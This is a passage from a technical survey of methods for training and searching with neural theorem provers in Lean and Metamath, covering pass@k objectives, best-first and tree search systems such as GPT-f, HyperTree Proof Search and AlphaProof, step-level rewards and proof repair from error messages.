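He blames reinforcement learning for the lack of variety because the original base model proved nothing. But that comparison leaves out the intermediate supervised model, which already proves about 47% of the problems in 32 attempts. His 17% for the final model is also far below the 48–49% that other researchers report, so his setup probably kept it from finding many proofs. Varied openings may still help, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the lack of variety.

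### Changes to the training formula

The simplest remedy for groups without signal is to increase the group size G, but at p = 0.0001 a group needs about 23,000 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Yue et al. increased G from 8 to 32 on mathematics problems with final answers. Pass@128 improved slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. He et al. used groups of 32 in Lean but did not compare group sizes.

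Another remedy is to discard groups without signal and keep sampling until the batch is full. This leaves the advantages unchanged but keeps the discarded groups from diluting the update. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, it takes about 13 groups on average to get a useful one. Yue and colleagues found that DAPO, an algorithm with this kind of filter, needed three to six times as many samples per batch. Its pass@1 was higher than GRPO's, but its pass@256 was slightly lower. He and colleagues used a similar filter in Lean in all their GRPO runs, so their results don't isolate its effect. Filtering can't help with a statement whose groups all fail, because it removes that statement from training.

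An entropy term adds a bonus to the objective when the model spreads its probability over more outputs. But randomness in individual tokens is a poor measure of variety in solutions. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models were more uncertain about each token yet produced a narrower range of final answers. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature to match the entropy of its starting model, it still did worse than the starting model at large k. The unlikeliness reward applies to whole proofs rather than tokens, and it has been tested more directly in Lean than other novelty terms.

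A pass@k objective changes the goal itself. Instead of p, training maximises the expected pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

With k = 32, the factor in front of ∇p is about 32 at p = 0.0001, 23 at p = 0.01, and practically zero at p = 0.5. Statements that the model will almost certainly prove within k attempts therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

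*RSPO* (2025) gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient from n attempts, of which c succeed. It multiplies the usual weight of each success by k × choose(n − c, k − 1)/choose(n − 1, k − 1). For n = 32 and k = 8, the multiplier is 8 for one success, 3.6 for four and 0.03 for 16. If there are no successes, the estimate is still zero.

These objectives can make a model worse at single attempts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that parameter changes that help with hard problems may conflict with those that help with easy ones. Because a pass@k objective gives the hard problems more weight, average pass@1 can fall even as pass@k rises. Estimation noise is another difficulty. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average to zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

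A lower pass@1 would often be acceptable for provers, since Lean can pick out one correct proof from thousands of attempts. However, no one appears to have published a test of a pass@k objective with a proof checker.

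## Tree search over proof steps: GPT-f, HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof

Tree search looks for successful steps within a single proof attempt. If Lean rejects a tactic, the prover tries another from the same state, so a mistake that Lean can detect wastes only one tactic.

In the 14-step proof from earlier, the model gets each step right with probability 0.5, so it writes the whole proof correctly about once in 16,384 attempts. If Lean immediately rejects half of the wrong tactics, two thirds of the tactics it accepts are right, so a prover that resamples after each error finishes with probability (2/3)^14, or about one in 290. If Lean rejected every wrong tactic, the prover would always finish, after 28 tactics on average.

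In practice, Lean accepts many useless tactics, so the prover has to keep several tactics at each state. Eight tries at one state include a right tactic with probability 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6%. The chance of this happening at all 14 states along a path is about 95%, so the resulting tree very probably contains a proof. But if Lean accepts six of every eight tactics, the tree has 6^14, or 78 billion, states at its deepest level. A search that always picked the right branch would expand only 14 states, so provers need a good way to decide which state to expand next.

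### GPT-f and best-first search

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built the original GPT-f for Metamath, a formal system in which every proof step applies an earlier theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, a prover can use the theorem that A = B and B = C imply A = C. The goal determines A and C, but the model has to generate B. If it chooses 4 + 1, the subgoals are 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5.

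Metamath has no high-level tactics, so its proofs are long. The proofs that Polu and Sutskever generated for division problems with numbers of up to 18 digits averaged 292 steps.

GPT-f uses best-first search, which always expands the open goal with the highest priority:

```
queue = [the theorem]
repeat up to 128 times, or until the theorem is proved:
    remove the goal with the highest priority from the queue
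    sample 32 tactics for it and drop duplicates
    run them in the checker and drop those it rejects
    add the new subgoals to the proof tree and the queue
```

In the basic version, a goal's priority is its cumulative log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of the tactics that lead to it from the theorem. This favours the paths to which the policy assigns the highest probability. But every additional tactic lowers the sum, so the search tends to spread out before it goes deep. For example, a goal reached by four tactics with a probability of 50% each has a path probability of 6.25%, so the search expands it after a goal reached by one tactic with a probability of 10%.

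Polu and Sutskever then replaced this priority with a learned value function. They ran searches on the training theorems and recorded whether the search proved each goal it visited. They trained the model to predict this outcome, then set each goal's priority to its predicted probability of being proved, multiplied by the probabilities for its siblings (the other subgoals of the same tactic). Depth no longer counts against a goal. They labeled a goal as a failure even if the search ran out of time to prove it, so some of the labels are wrong.

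The test ran four searches on each of about 1,000 held-out theorems. The table gives the percentage proved before and after each round of training on the model's own searches.

| Model size (parameters) | Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | Policy only | 34.8 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| 160 million | Policy and value function | 34.8 | 39.3 | 40.7 |
| 700 million | Policy only | 42.6 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
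| 700 million | Policy and value function | 42.6 | 44.6 | 47.2 |

Two rounds of training on its own proofs improved the larger model's result by 0.6 percentage points without a value function and by 4.7 with one. Part of that difference may come from the additional training proofs that a better search finds. Pre-training had a larger effect than either, raising the model's result from 31.6% to 42.6% before these rounds.

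With twice as many expansions and 32 searches per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.5% of the validation theorems and 56.2% of the test theorems. The best earlier system had proved 21.2%. GPT-f also found 23 proofs shorter than those in the main Metamath library, and the library's maintainers adopted them.

### Predicting the length of the remaining proof

The 2022 version of GPT-f instead predicts the size of the remaining proof, using the 11 buckets mentioned earlier. Polu and colleagues assigned bucket 0 to goals the search had not proved, bucket 1 to proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 to progressively shorter proofs. The value of a goal is the average bucket number, weighted by the model's probabilities and scaled from 0 to 1.

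This favours goals with short proofs, but reducing the model's prediction to one number loses information. A goal that is equally likely to have a very short proof or none gets a value of 0.5, the same as a goal that certainly has a proof of medium length.

Polu and colleagues compared the three priorities on two validation sets, with the same budget per search. The table gives percentages of theorems proved.

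| Priority | mathlib, pass@1 | mathlib, pass@8 | miniF2F, pass@1 | miniF2F, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative log-probability | 46.7 | 57.5 | 28.4 | 33.6 |
| Predicted outcome | 55.6 | 65.9 | 28.3 | 34.7 |
| Predicted proof size | 56.3 | 66.3 | 28.5 | 35.5 |

Each value function added about nine points on mathlib, and their results differed by less than one point. The models in the last two rows had also trained on proofs from their own searches, which may explain some of the gain. On miniF2F, pass@1 hardly changed. The value function had learned from searches on mathlib theorems, and Polu and colleagues conclude that this knowledge transfers poorly to competition problems.

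### HyperTree Proof Search

Best-first search can jump between unrelated, half-finished proofs. Lample and colleagues designed HyperTree Proof Search to work on one complete plan at a time. It treats proving as an AND-OR tree, in which one tactic can be enough to prove a goal (OR), but the prover must prove every subgoal that tactic creates (AND).

Each pass of the search has three steps:

1. Select a partial proof. Starting at the theorem, choose the tactic with the highest score, then do the same at every subgoal it creates. Stop each branch at a goal that is already solved or that the search has not expanded yet.
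2. Expand the open goals at the ends of the branches. Sample tactics for each goal, run them in the checker and keep the valid ones.
3. Back up the values. Give each of these goals a value of 1 if it is now solved, 0 if every sampled tactic failed, and otherwise the value function's estimate of the chance of proving it. Then work back towards the theorem, giving each parent goal the product of its subgoals' values.

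If the prover managed to solve all the open goals from step 1, it would have a complete proof. For Metamath and Lean, the score of tactic t at goal g is

Q(g, t) + c × P(t | g) × √(visits to g) / (1 + N(g, t))

where Q is the average value from earlier passes through this tactic, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has selected it, and c is a constant. The second term is large for tactics that the policy likes but the search has rarely tried. As N grows, the measured average Q matters more and the policy's opinion matters less.

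For example, suppose a tactic splits the theorem into goals A and B. The search has already chosen tactics that split A into A1 and A2, and turn B into B1. It now expands A1, A2 and B1. One of the new tactics solves A1, so its value is 1, and the value function gives A2 a value of 0.1 and B1 a value of 0.5. The backup is then

```
A       = 1 × 0.1   = 0.1
B       = 0.5
theorem = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
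```

If the search had already selected the top tactic three times, with an average value of 0.15, the new average is (3 × 0.15 + 0.05)/4 = 0.125. With c = 1 and a policy probability of 0.6, the tactic's score falls from 0.45 to 0.39. If the theorem's only other tactic has one earlier visit, an average value of 0.2 and a policy probability of 0.2, its score rises from 0.40 to 0.42, so the next pass selects that tactic instead.

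The product is the probability of proving all the subgoals, assuming they are independent. *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (2021) had already multiplied learned subgoal values this way in TacticToe, a prover for another proof assistant, HOL4. Each pass of TacticToe's search followed a single path to a leaf.

Lample and colleagues followed all the subgoals at once so that the search wouldn't overlook one that seems easy but is impossible. That could happen if proving were treated as a two-player game, where one player picks tactics and an opponent picks the hardest subgoal, because a game-playing search concentrates on the opponent's most likely moves. Checking every subgoal is feasible because most tactics create only one or two.

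### Results on Metamath and Lean

HyperTree Proof Search, using a model trained only on human proofs, proved 65.4% of the held-out Metamath validation theorems with 32 attempts per theorem, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f. The two systems also used different model architectures and pre-training data, so the search may not account for the whole difference.

Lample and colleagues then trained the system on its own searches. By the end of training, it had proved 82.6% of the validation theorems at least once. This figure is not comparable to the 65.4%, because the system had attempted these theorems during training, though without seeing their human proofs. On test theorems it had not attempted during training, pass@32 rose from 61.2% to 72.4%.

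The same caution applies to the results on miniF2F-curriculum, a set of 327 competition exercises that Polu and colleagues had formalized. HyperTree Proof Search proved 139 of them (42%) during seven days of training, whereas GPT-f had proved 100 (31%). Both systems trained on these statements. On the miniF2F test problems, pass@64 was 40.6% for HyperTree Proof Search and 36.6% for GPT-f.

HyperTree Proof Search did especially well on Equations, a small formal environment that Lample and colleagues built for proving identities between mathematical expressions. Equations has no human proofs, so the model first learned from randomly generated theorems, which were much simpler than the 160 textbook identities in the evaluation. Without further training, the model never proved more than 36% of the identities, even with a similar number of attempts. With training on its own searches, it proved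 91.3%, including an identity for tan(3x) whose proof took 117 steps.

### Training the value function and the policy

GPT-f's training data counted any goal that the search had not proved as a failure. Lample and colleagues instead trained their value function to predict the search's final estimate for an unproved goal. They set the target to zero only if every sampled tactic had failed or had led to other goals with a target of zero.

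They compared this with several alternatives, each in its own training run. The Metamath figures are pass@8, and the Equations figures are the percentage of identities the system proved at least once.

| Version | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.6 | 57.4 | 78.1 |
| Zero target for every unsolved goal | 67.6 | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| No value function | 64.8 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
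| Same search settings in every attempt | 69.8 | 56.2 | 73.8 |

Removing the value function lowered all three results. On Equations, keeping it but training it with zero targets was even worse, probably because those targets are too low for goals that the search has not finished. The same targets did almost no harm on Metamath. The full system also randomly varies its search settings, such as the exploration constant, between attempts, which helped on Equations but made little difference on Metamath.

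The choice of proofs for training the policy mattered even more. A search often finds several proofs of a theorem, some of them roundabout. Training the policy on all of them gave a pass@8 of 57.4% on the Metamath validation theorems, while training it on only the shortest gave 68.6%. On Equations, the results were 37.5% and 71.3%. The full system reached 78.1% on Equations because it also learned from the shortest proofs of every subgoal it had solved.

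### Online training compared with expert iteration

Lample and colleagues ran search and training at the same time instead of alternating between long rounds of each. Prover machines send their search results to trainer machines, which continuously update the model, and the provers fetch the latest version every five minutes. A newly found proof can therefore help with other searches on the same day.

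Another experiment on Equations tested the value of frequent updates by letting the provers fetch a new model only every hour or every six hours. The more often the provers updated, the faster the proportion of proved identities rose and the higher it ended.

On Metamath, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* compared online training with only one baseline, a model that was never updated. The fixed model levelled off at 66% of the validation theorems. With the same number of attempts, the model trained online had proved more than 74% after seven days and was still improving.

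Lample and colleagues conclude that online training is much faster than expert iteration. The direct evidence comes from the Equations environment, where updates every six hours stood in for rounds of expert iteration. Polu and colleagues' procedure also differs by restarting from the base model in each round. The Metamath result shows that learning during the search works better than repeated attempts with a fixed model, which agrees with the control experiment for GPT-f.

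### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof also scores tactics by combining an average value with an exploration term. Hubert and colleagues give the score of tactic a at state s as

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √(visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where π is the policy, τ is a temperature that evens out its preferences, and c(s) grows slowly as the search revisits the state. The value function predicts V, which is minus the number of tactics still needed. To turn this into a number between 0 and 1, AlphaProof uses

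Q = γ^(−V − 1)

with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, Q is 1 if one tactic will finish the proof, 0.91 if ten will, and 0.37 if it takes 100.

The open program REAP uses the same formulas, and Wang and colleagues publish its settings. The temperature that evens out the policy's probabilities is 150, so high that if the policy assigns one tactic a millionth of another's probability, that tactic still gets 91% as much weight in the score. The policy therefore matters mainly when it generates the tactics, and much less when the search chooses between them.

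A fixed sample of tactics can leave the search stuck if it doesn't include a right one. AlphaProof uses progressive sampling to avoid this. When a state has received many visits, the search asks the policy for more tactics there. The rule is to sample again whenever

number of times sampled ≤ C × (visits to the state)^α

REAP samples six tactics at a time, with C = 0.05 and α = 0.6, so a state gets its second batch after about 150 visits and its third after about 470. If 2% of the policy's tactics at a state are right, the first batch has an 11% chance of containing a right one, and three batches have a 30% chance. Only states that the search visits often get the extra samples.

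When a tactic creates several independent subgoals, each AlphaProof simulation follows only one of them. The search replaces Q with 1 − Q in the score, so it prefers the subgoal that looks hardest. This avoids wasting work on the other subgoals when one is impossible. In the earlier example with a badly chosen middle term, the subgoals were n + k ≤ n, which is generally false, and n ≤ m + k, which is true. Proving the second would be useless because the first can't be proved in general.

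AlphaProof also keeps a single tree for the entire attempt. Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to a move and then search from the new position, a prover can return to any earlier proof state and continue from there. AlphaProof can therefore shift its effort between plans until it finds a proof or a disproof, or its budget runs out.

### Two ways to combine subgoals

HyperTree Proof Search multiplies the values of the subgoals, while AlphaProof passes up the value of the hardest one. For subgoals that need 3 and 10 more tactics, AlphaProof's value is −10, and the easier subgoal has no effect. To compare the two rules directly, we can apply both to estimated probabilities of success:

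| Estimates for the two subgoals | Product | Hardest subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The product is slightly higher for the uneven pair, but the hardest-subgoal rule gives the even pair a clearly higher value. If the prover solves the easier subgoal of the uneven pair, the product rises from 0.27 to 0.3, while the hardest-subgoal value stays at 0.3.

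The more accurate rule depends on how the subgoals are related. If they are independent, the product is the correct probability of proving both. But if both subgoals in the second row depend on the same difficult lemma, the prover will either prove both or neither, and the product is half the true probability of 0.5. The error grows with the number of subgoals. Ten related subgoals with an estimate of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, which could make the search abandon a sensible plan.

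AlphaProof's rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the number of subgoals. A tactic that creates ten subgoals of five steps each gets a better value than one that creates a single subgoal of six steps, even though the ten subgoals need 50 steps in total. The two systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which rule works better.

### Rewards for reaching new proof states

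A learned value function is least useful on the theorems where guidance matters most. If the prover has never proved anything similar, the value function may give every state an equally low score, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) addresses sparse rewards with a search called RMaxTS, which gives the prover a bonus for reaching proof states it has not seen before. The idea comes from RMax, an older reinforcement learning method that treats anything unexplored as if it offered the highest possible reward. Because the prover can earn the bonus without finishing a proof, the bonus can guide the search even when Lean rejects every complete attempt.

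RMaxTS works with a whole-proof model, which writes a complete proof for Lean to check. If Lean finds an error, the program cuts the proof off at the first one, adds the current proof state as a comment, and has the model continue from there. The search can also go back to an earlier point in the proof, which is useful when Lean accepted a tactic that led to a dead end.

However, a prover can keep reaching new states forever by adding true but useless facts to the hypotheses, without getting closer to a proof. The method therefore depends on the policy to suggest mostly sensible tactics.

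The search raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's best result on the miniF2F test set from 60.2% to 63.5%, a gain of about eight problems. On the test set of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the best result rose from 23.7% to 25.3%, a gain of three problems. These gains come from both restarting from partial proofs and rewarding new states, so the effect of the reward alone may be smaller.

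### BFS-Prover-V2

Best-first search is still used with much stronger models. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present BFS-Prover-V2 in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*. The prover samples only three tactics at each state and adjusts the cumulative log-probability for path length to counter the bias against deep goals. In the earlier example, simply dividing the cumulative log-probability by the number of tactics would rank the goal at depth four ahead of the one at depth one.

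They trained the model by expert iteration on about three million machine-translated statements, with around ten million searches per round. After each round, they ranked the tactics in successful proofs by the probability the model gave them. They removed the most probable tactics, because the model learns nothing new from them, and the least probable, which according to their case studies are often needlessly complicated rather than insightful.

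This filter is risky for a prover that will make many attempts, because removing improbable tactics could discard the steps needed to prove hard theorems. The GRPO experiments by He and colleagues, described in the previous section, showed the benefit of giving more weight to correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability. The two findings may still be compatible, because He and colleagues ranked whole proofs, while BFS-Prover-V2 filters single tactics.

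When progress stalled, Xin, Zheng and colleagues used what they call a soft reset. The current prover re-proved all the old statements, usually with shorter proofs. They filtered these proofs more strictly and used them to train a new model from the base model. The new model scored lower on miniF2F at first but beat the previous best after more rounds. They interpret this as an escape from patterns the old model had developed.

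For hard theorems, they added a planner, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It proposes a list of intermediate facts, and several copies of the prover work on the first one in parallel. As soon as one copy succeeds, the fact becomes a hypothesis that later steps can use, and all the copies move on to the next. If the copies get stuck, the planner revises the list, taking into account the facts already proved.

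The 32-billion-parameter version solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems without the planner and 95.1% with it, a difference of 22 problems. With a planner, the prover finds several short proofs instead of one long one, which avoids much of the exponential fall in p. But the planner is also a powerful reasoning model, so part of the improvement comes from its mathematical ability rather than the search.

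### Fewer but heavier steps in REAP

REAP's model, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 25,000 competition problems in five stages, doubling the number of simulations per search from one stage to the next. A separate, larger model with 8 billion parameters selects relevant library theorems at each state. Replacing it with a simple rule-based selector lowered the result on miniF2F from 79.9% to 75.8%.

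The value function made surprisingly little difference. REAP solved 195 of the 244 problems with it and 193 without it. Using it also shortened the proofs by about one step on average. Earlier systems gained much more from learned values, but the experiments are not equivalent. Wang and colleagues switched off the value function only at test time, after it had guided the searches that produced the training data, whereas Lample and colleagues trained a separate system without one. Good guidance may also matter less when REAP runs 32 searches of up to 8,192 simulations per problem.

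Training changed the way the prover works. Wang and colleagues compared three versions on 151 problems that all of them could solve:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Average states in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Median length of a tactic, in characters | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Median time for Lean to run a tactic | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |

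Up to stage 4, the prover mostly became better at choosing tactics. The tree shrank by more than 90%, while the tactics hardly changed. In stage 5, the model began to pack several operations into one tactic. The number of steps halved again, but each tactic's length and running time in Lean almost tripled.

Multiplying the number of states by the time per tactic gives a rough estimate of the time Lean spends on each problem, excluding rejected tactics. The estimate falls from 28 seconds to 2.5 seconds by stage 4, then rises to about 5 seconds in stage 5, so the smaller tree in stage 5 doesn't mean less computation.

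The training objective encourages this behaviour because it counts tactics and ignores how much each one does. At the extreme, a model could write the whole proof as one tactic. It would get the best possible score, but the search would have no intermediate states, and step-by-step proving would become whole-proof generation. Wang and colleagues suggest including execution time or text length in the objective.

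Working step by step can also help a prover use powerful tactics, because it can try an ambitious one and immediately see whether it works. Xin, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a competition problem about a function f on the integers, where f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) for smaller n. The task is to prove that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 did this with a single call to Lean's simplifier, which applied the two rules until nothing was left to prove. The whole-proof model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote more than 2,000 lines that worked out the intermediate values one by one. BFS-Prover-V2's developers chose this example to illustrate the advantage, and it may not be typical.

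### Step search compared with whole-proof sampling

Published comparisons do not settle which format is better. Xin, Zheng and colleagues collected these results on the miniF2F test set:

| Prover | Format | Reported budget | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V1, 7B | Steps | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 70.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | Steps | Accumulative | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B, with planner | Steps | Accumulative | 95.1% |
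| Kimina-Prover, 72B | Whole proofs | 1,024 | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | Whole proofs | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | Whole proofs | 8,192 | 92.2% |

Without a planner, the step-by-step provers are behind. But the models differ in size and training data, and a result reported as "accumulative" has no stated number of attempts to compare with 8,192.

Even budgets with exact numbers are hard to compare. If BFS-Prover-V1's budget stands for 2,048 searches with 600 expansions of two tactics each, it allows about 2.5 million tactics per problem, and Lean has to run every one. Goedel-Prover-V2 needs only 8,192 checks, but each attempt can contain up to 30,000 tokens, mostly reasoning in ordinary language, for a total of up to 246 million. At 20 tokens per tactic, BFS-Prover-V1 would generate about 49 million. The step-by-step prover thus uses far more Lean time, but the whole-proof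 prover may use several times as much language-model time.

Testing one model in both formats avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is the main example, and its best results on miniF2F with and without tree search differ by only about three points.

AlphaProof has the strongest result for step-by-step search. With two minutes on one TPU per problem, it solved 27.9% of a held-out set of Putnam competition problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671 billion. But AlphaProof's training was exceptionally large and included Putnam problems from other years, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

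## Getting a signal from rejected attempts

Expert iteration discards a rejected proof, and GRPO makes all of it less likely. Both methods use only the pass/fail result, though Lean's response also gives the position of the first error, an error message, the steps that passed, and sometimes complete proofs of intermediate facts.

### What Lean reports about a failed proof

*Compile to Compress* includes a failed attempt to show that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20 for every natural number n. Here is its outline, with Lean's response on the right:

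```
h2:  4^(n+1) leaves remainder 4
     h4:  n + 1 ≥ 1                        proved
     h5:  the claim of h2, by induction on the exponent
          exponent 0                       error: unsolved goals (False)
          exponent m + 1                   error: no goals to be solved
h6:  20 leaves remainder 8                 proved
h7:  4^(n+1) + 20 leaves remainder 0       error: unsolved goals
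```

All remainders are after division by 12. The model introduced each labelled fact with `have`, a tactic for stating and proving an intermediate fact. The plan is sound, because the remainders 4 and 8 add up to 12. But the induction starts at exponent 0, where the claim is false because 4^0 = 1 leaves remainder 1. Lean's simplifier therefore reduces the claim to `False`.

Lean continued past this error as if h2 had a proof, and found two more problems. It also accepted the proofs of h4 and h6. The remaining goal in h7 is true and follows from h2 and h6, so the model only needed a better tactic there. With a pass/fail reward, this attempt still scores 0.

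### Rewards for individual steps

Kim and Yun use Lean's feedback to score every tactic in an attempt:

```
any tactic in an accepted proof                      1
before the first error in a rejected proof       −0.05
at or after the first error                      −0.10
```

One method subtracts the group's average pass/fail reward from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is usually the tactic's name, such as `induction`, and largely determines what follows.

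If Lean rejects all four attempts in a group, ordinary GRPO has no signal. With these scores, the first token of each tactic gets −0.10 if the tactic is an error and −0.05 if it comes before one, so training discourages errors twice as strongly. If Lean accepts one of the four, the steps in the accepted proof score 0.75, while those in the others score −0.35 for errors and −0.30 for the steps before them. No step in a rejected proof gets a positive score, so "partial credit" here means a smaller penalty.

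Suppose we assign each error in the failed proof above to the line where Lean reports it. Then `induction` gets only −0.05, although it was the mistake that made h5 unprovable, and the correct proof of h6 gets −0.10 because it comes after the reported error. Kim and Yun's argument that everything after an error continues from an invalid beginning holds only for steps that depend on the error, and h6 doesn't depend on it.

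They trained two 7-billion-parameter whole-proof models on 10,000 examples and compared the method with GRPO that used only the outcome reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and training | miniF2F, pass@32 | miniF2F, pass@64 | ProofNet, pass@32 | ProofNet, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
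| Outcome and step rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| Outcome reward only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Step rewards improved on outcome-only training by 0 to 1.4 points. On miniF2F, that is at most three or four problems, and the reported standard deviations go up to one point.

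It is also unclear how much distinguishing valid from invalid steps helped. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a rejected proof the same −0.10, STP-Lean solved 57.7% of miniF2F at pass@32 and 58.7% at pass@64, about the same as before. Results on ProofNet fell by about one point. Much of the gain on miniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, also tried to build structured rewards from Lean's detailed feedback. They got no favourable results and found a simple reward for success or failure sufficient. Their prover instead receives Lean's error message as text in the middle of its reasoning and then rewrites the proof. Training two 7-billion-parameter models this way raised pass@128 on miniF2F by 2.0 and 3.2 points.

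### Repairing the failed proof

Error messages are useful for repair because very different proofs fail in the same few ways. *Compile to Compress* reports that three messages accounted for 52% of Kimina-Prover's errors on miniF2F: "linarith failed to find a contradiction" (`linarith` is a tactic for linear inequalities), "unknown identifier" and "unsolved goals". A prover that learns to fix an unknown identifier in one proof can probably fix that kind of error in others.

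The method inserts each message into the proof at the line where the error occurred. The prompt contains only the statement and the model's latest failed proof with these messages, so it stays short however many repairs the model makes. With one fresh attempt and one repair per problem, a model trained on messages inserted in place solved 284 of 477 miniF2F problems, while one trained on messages at the end of the proof solved 246. Two fresh attempts by the untrained model solved 277.

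To create the first training examples, the method pairs a failed proof with a correct proof of the same statement, both written by the prover. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes the reasoning that leads from the failed proof to the correct one. Further examples come from expert iteration on the prover's successful repairs.

The mix of errors shifts during this training. The prover learns to fix the common, superficial errors, so the proofs that still fail contain harder ones. Repairs can also introduce errors that never appeared in a first attempt. Unknown identifiers made up 40% of the errors in the first training data for Kimina-Prover. When the trained model later worked on hard miniF2F problems, they made up 2%, while failures of `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, rose from 7% to 40%. Some of this shift must come from the problems being harder.

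In the example, the trained prover replaced the faulty induction entirely. It proved by induction on n that the whole sum leaves remainder 0, starting from 4 + 20 = 24, and Lean accepted the new proof. Such a complete change is unusual. In manual checks of four sets of training examples, at least 186 of every 200 repairs kept much of the failed proof.

### Repair compared with fresh attempts

A fair comparison counts every repair as an attempt. *Compile to Compress* does this with Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, allowing 64 proofs per problem and, on PutnamBench, also testing 256. Its random search picks either the original statement or one of the earlier failed proofs, all with equal probability. The model then writes a fresh proof if the search picked the statement, or repairs the failed proof it picked. The guided search uses a learned value function to choose among the same options.

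| Training and search | miniF2F | ProofNet | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench, 64 proofs | PutnamBench, 256 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fresh attempts | 84.4% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 32 solved | 41 solved |
| Trained on direct proofs, fresh attempts | 84.8% | 19.1% | 12.5% | 28 | 44 |
| Trained to repair, random search | 84.4% | 23.7% | 30.3% | 63 | 104 |
| Trained to repair, guided search | 86.9% | 24.3% | 34.4% | 63 | 110 |

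Training on additional direct proofs helped little, so extra training data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Some of the improvement came from the search, without training. The original model solved 46 PutnamBench problems when it could repair its proofs in a random search. Training on the first set of repairs raised this to 47, and expert iteration raised it to 63. On ProofNet, expert iteration lowered the result from 26.4% to 23.7%.

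The original model solved surprisingly few PutnamBench problems here, 32 with 64 attempts, whereas Lin and colleagues, who developed it, report 43 with 32 attempts. The difference in setup may exaggerate the benefit of repair, although 110 solved problems is still well above the 86 that Lin and colleagues reached with 184 attempts and up to two revisions of each.

Repair is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often than a fresh attempt. In a random search with 64 attempts, about five are fresh and the other 59 are repairs. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.0001 and a repair with probability 0.001. Then 64 fresh attempts have a 0.6% chance of producing a valid proof, while the mixed search has a 5.8% chance. If the two probabilities were swapped, the mixed search would do worse.

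miniF2F improved so little because fresh attempts already solve most of it. The benefit was on the 38 problems the original model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. On these, 64 fresh attempts by the trained model solved four, and the guided search solved ten. Even there, individual repairs rarely worked. The trained model fixed 4% of the "failed to synthesize" errors, but only 0.07% of the `linarith` failures, which often occur because the inequality is false or needs a new idea to prove.

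Lin and colleagues' self-correction keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt along with the failed proof. With 32 attempts, which produce up to 96 proofs counting revisions, it solved 90.4% of miniF2F. Fresh sampling solved 89.8% with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128, so self-correction had almost no advantage per proof. Self-correction looks better when measured by tokens, because an attempt and its revisions share a limit of 40,000 tokens, while each fresh attempt has a limit of 30,000.

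Allowing more revisions made a clearer difference. With five revisions per attempt and a longer context, the model averaged 92.7% at 32 attempts, slightly above its 92.2% with 8,192 fresh attempts. Removing the error messages lowered the results significantly, so the model was using them, not just rechecking its work.

### Relabelling what an attempt did prove

An attempt that fails to prove its target may have proved something else. Hindsight experience replay, a method from reinforcement learning, treats what an attempt achieved as if it had been the goal. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to a prover for first-order logic, a simpler language than Lean's.

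The prover starts with the axioms and the negation of the conjecture. It repeatedly combines statements to derive new ones until it reaches a contradiction, which proves the conjecture. A neural network scores the derived statements to decide which to use next. Normally, the network could learn only from successful searches, where the statements that led to the contradiction serve as positive examples.

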